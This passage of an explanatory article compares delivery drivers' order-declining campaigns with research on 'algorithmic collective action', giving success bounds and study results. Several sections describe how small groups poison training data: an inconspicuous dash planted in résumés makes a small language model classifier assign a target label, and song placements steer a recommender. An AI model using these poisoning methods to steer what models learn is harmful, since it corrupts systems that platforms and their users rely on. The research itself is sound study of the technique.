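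Both cases involve higher pay across a whole market, so they do not show how quickly drivers would respond to a local campaign. But in the four-shift example, just ten additional drivers who accept every order would cut participants' income from about $3.6 to about $1 an hour. In Fortune (2026), the Seattle researchers suggested that raising earnings might require a limit on the number of active drivers, like the taxi medallion systems some cities once used. A shift agreement does not set such a limit, because it binds only the drivers who join it.

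## How the model extends earlier work on learning algorithms

The mathematical study of algorithmic collective action began with platforms that learn from their users' data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied how large a group must be to change what such a platform learns. Users had tried such tactics long before, and other researchers had studied "data strikes", in which users withhold their data. The 2023 paper added a general theory and a formula for the group's chance of success. Two of its four authors, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later wrote *Decline Now* with Sigg.

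### Planting a signal

Suppose a freelancing platform trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to recognize skills from résumés. Members of a collective add an inconspicuous mark to their résumés and attach the label they want, such as "database administrator". If the classifier learns to associate the mark with the label, it will give that label to any later résumé with the mark. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

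In the simplest case, the classifier is the best possible one for the data it was trained on. The collective's success is then at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

- S(α) is the probability that the classifier gives the target label to a randomly chosen résumé once someone adds the mark.
- α is the collective's share of the people who supply data.
- ξ is an upper limit on how often the mark already occurs in ordinary résumés.
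- Δ measures the competition from other labels. Among ordinary résumés with the mark, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the target label. (It has nothing to do with δ, the pay increase in the DoorDash model.)

The formula compares two groups of marked résumés. The collective supplies a fraction α of all the data, and all of its résumés have the mark and the target label. Marked résumés from everyone else make up at most a fraction (1 − α)ξ of the data. If the collective's résumés far outnumber the other marked résumés, the classifier will learn the collective's label.

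If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 has the mark and Δ takes its worst value of 1, a collective of 1% is guaranteed a success rate of about 90%. If the mark is ten times rarer, a collective of 0.1% has the same guarantee.

Real classifiers are imperfect. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of this in August 2024, and Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give the bound as

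S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Here ε, which must be below 0.5, measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. A larger ε lowers the guarantee.

If nobody else uses the mark, ξ is zero and the formula implies that a collective of any size will succeed. This is unrealistic because the theory assumes that the platform knows the exact distribution of the data, while a real classifier needs enough examples to learn the mark.

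Hardt and colleagues therefore tested the idea on 29,783 résumés from a large freelance platform. They used 25,000 to train a small language model to recognize ten IT skills and kept the rest for testing. To mark a résumé, they inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words. They varied the number of marked résumés and other conditions over more than 2,000 training runs.

When members could change both text and label, they consistently controlled the result with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Freelancers may be unable to change their labels, so the researchers also tried altering only the text of résumés that already had the target label. This required altering about 10% of the résumés in the target category, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The classifier then included the target skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

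Longer training made both versions more effective. A well-trained classifier picks up real patterns better, and it picks up the planted one better too.

### Moving one song

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applied the idea to music fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist. Each fan adds the same song to a playlist. The service trains its recommender on users' playlists, so the fans can influence which songs it suggests to other people.

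The effect depends on where fans place the target song. In one strategy, each fan inserts it right after the least common song in the playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the study's data appeared only once, so a single insertion could largely determine what the recommender learned to suggest after such a track. In a second strategy, better suited to larger groups, fans insert the target song just before songs that are common in the group's playlists.

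The researchers trained a public version of the recommender used by the streaming service Deezer on a million playlists from US Spotify users. Their simulated collectives controlled between 10 and 20,000 playlists. The researchers measured the effect as amplification. This is the share of test playlists for which the recommender suggested the song, divided by the share of playlists the collective had altered.

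Amplification reached about 25 when the collective controlled 0.025% of the playlists, or roughly 250. The song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the training data. The absolute effect was modest, since the song was recommended for about 0.6% of playlists. But a group of about the same size achieved nothing by inserting the song at random positions.

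Fans need to know which songs are rare, but the service does not publish its training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner showed that public stream counts are a workable substitute. With counts collected in 2024, a collective of 1% achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information, even though the playlists were at least seven years old.

### Why drivers need a larger group

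| | Résumés | Playlists | DoorDash orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members control | Their training data and the mark on later résumés | The position of one song in their playlists | Whether they accept an offer |
| Measure of success | Share of marked résumés that get the target label | Recommendations relative to altered playlists | Dollars per hour |
| Cost to members | A small mark, though changing the label may be hard | One added song | Orders lost to other drivers |
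| Cost to others | Less accurate labels for the platform | Slightly fewer recommendations for many other artists | Higher pay per order for DoorDash |
| Who else benefits | Anyone who knows the mark | The artist | In oversupply, drivers who accept everything |

The percentages aren't comparable because the three measures of success are too different. A freelancer with the right label may still get no work, and a recommended song may go unplayed. But the studies do explain why group size matters so much more for drivers.

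A collective can influence a learned rule by targeting a rare feature. For example, a group that submits 0.5% of all résumés can supply nearly all of those that contain an unusual dash. Drivers have no equivalent feature to target, because in oversupply a single non-participant can take any order before its pay reaches $7. The closest equivalent would be a place or an hour in which hardly anyone else is working, which is roughly what the shift proposal is meant to create.

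Drivers also lose more than fans when they start a campaign with too few members. They give up most of their income while they recruit others, whereas fans who fail to promote a song lose almost nothing.

Sigg and colleagues attribute the smaller returns in their model to the rigidity of the platform's rule, which gives a collective fewer ways to influence the outcome. That is only part of the explanation, because the studies also differ in what people are competing for. A platform can give the same label to any number of freelancers, but only one driver can deliver an order. If a learned rule assigned a fixed number of well-paid jobs, a planted signal would not create more of them. A fixed rule also doesn't always require a large group, since in the DoorDash model even a lone participant gains in undersupply.

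Small groups have little leverage in the model, but when 54 of 60 drivers participate, they still earn far more than base utility. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, a page from the researchers' own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, therefore overstates the contrast in saying that workers have "little to no leverage" over matching systems when there are too many of them. The page also describes such systems as common in ride-hailing, while the model is of food delivery.

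### What *Decline Now* adds and leaves out

The earlier studies mostly examine whether a group can succeed. *Decline Now* also examines whether each member would be better off outside the group, which depends on the supply of labour.

Hardt and colleagues discuss free riding only in their closing discussion. They suppose that joining costs each member an amount c, that members gain S(α), and that outsiders gain a fixed fraction γ of S(α). Joining is worthwhile if S(α) exceeds c/(1 − γ). Once a collective is large enough to meet this condition, everyone has a reason to join and it can sustain itself.

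In the DoorDash model, γ varies. It corresponds to F/(F + B), a non-participant's gain over base utility divided by a participant's gain. It is zero in undersupply. With 40 drivers, 36 of them participants, it is a little under 0.6. With 150 drivers, 149 of them participants, it is about 2.4, so the one non-participant gains more than twice as much as each participant. When γ is above 1, a driver is better off not joining, even if joining has no cost. Growth alone therefore won't make a campaign self-sustaining in this model, although it does in the 2023 discussion.

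*Decline Now* does not include a platform that learns from training data, so in the model, refusing one order never raises the starting pay of the next. If DoorDash did learn from refusals, starting pay might rise, but the company might also learn which drivers accept low-paid orders and send those orders to them first. Sigg and colleagues acknowledge that increasingly personalized pay makes it harder to know how to apply the tactic of jointly declining orders.

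The two earlier studies do not settle which effect would be stronger. In both, the platform trains on the data it receives without trying to detect or counter the collective. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave possible defences to future work.

### Rival groups, mistakes and privacy

Since 2025, researchers have mostly extended the theory of learned rules. Several of their results have counterparts for delivery drivers, although the researchers have not tested them on delivery work.

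**Several groups may act at once.** *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each planting its own signal. In some cases, groups that succeeded almost every time when acting alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2023 bound to any number of groups. The bound is weaker when groups use overlapping signals to pursue different outcomes, but overlap between groups with the same target does not weaken it.

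Drivers could have a similar problem if they disagreed about the threshold. Suppose 90% of idle drivers are participants. If all of them hold out for $7, they get 25% of orders in the DoorDash model. If half of them accept $6 instead, and the mix of idle drivers stays the same, the $6 group gets about 35% of orders and the $7 group less than 1%. Lower thresholds for cheaper areas, which some of #DeclineNow's critics wanted, could therefore undermine the campaign wherever the areas overlap. The $6 group would also earn more than before, so participants would have a reason to undercut each other.

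**Members may make mistakes.** In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues had some members of a résumé collective use the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes was more successful than one twice as large in which 40% made them.

Accepting low offers does even more damage in the DoorDash model, because an order needs twelve refusals in a row. If 90% of idle drivers are participants but each accepts one low offer in ten by mistake, participants get only about 7% of orders at $7 instead of 25%. For drivers, too, reducing these mistakes may therefore matter more than recruiting more participants.

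**Privacy protection can weaken a collective.** In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise. In tests on four datasets, including the résumés, a collective needed to be larger to achieve near-perfect success when privacy was stronger. A platform could in principle use privacy as a pretext for resisting its users, but the researchers found no evidence that any had done so. Strong protection also made the platform's own model less accurate.

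This matters for freelancers whom a learned model sorts or ranks. It has no bearing on the DoorDash model, in which nothing is trained.

In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) develop methods for a collective to estimate its likely effect from data before it acts. Drivers could use similar methods, since they cannot see how many drivers are idle or what share of them participate.

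### How researchers have used the DoorDash model

The field has grown quickly. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, scheduled a full-day workshop on the subject, with Mendler-Dünner among the organizers (*Algorithmic Collective Action*, 2025). But few researchers have worked on the DoorDash model itself, and little criticism of it has been published. Battiloro and colleagues describe it in a single sentence. Karan and colleagues say it can be used to analyse incentives and outcomes for delivery drivers, but their own experiments use résumés.

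*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the collection of cases for examples of organizing by artists, gig workers and contract workers, and argues that researchers have neglected what workers inside AI laboratories could do. FAccT's *Common Ground* (2026), the page for a workshop at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, uses the #DeclineNow campaign to illustrate how users can change an algorithm's behaviour. It places the campaign under the 2023 framework of coordinated changes to data, although drivers in the DoorDash model don't change any training data.
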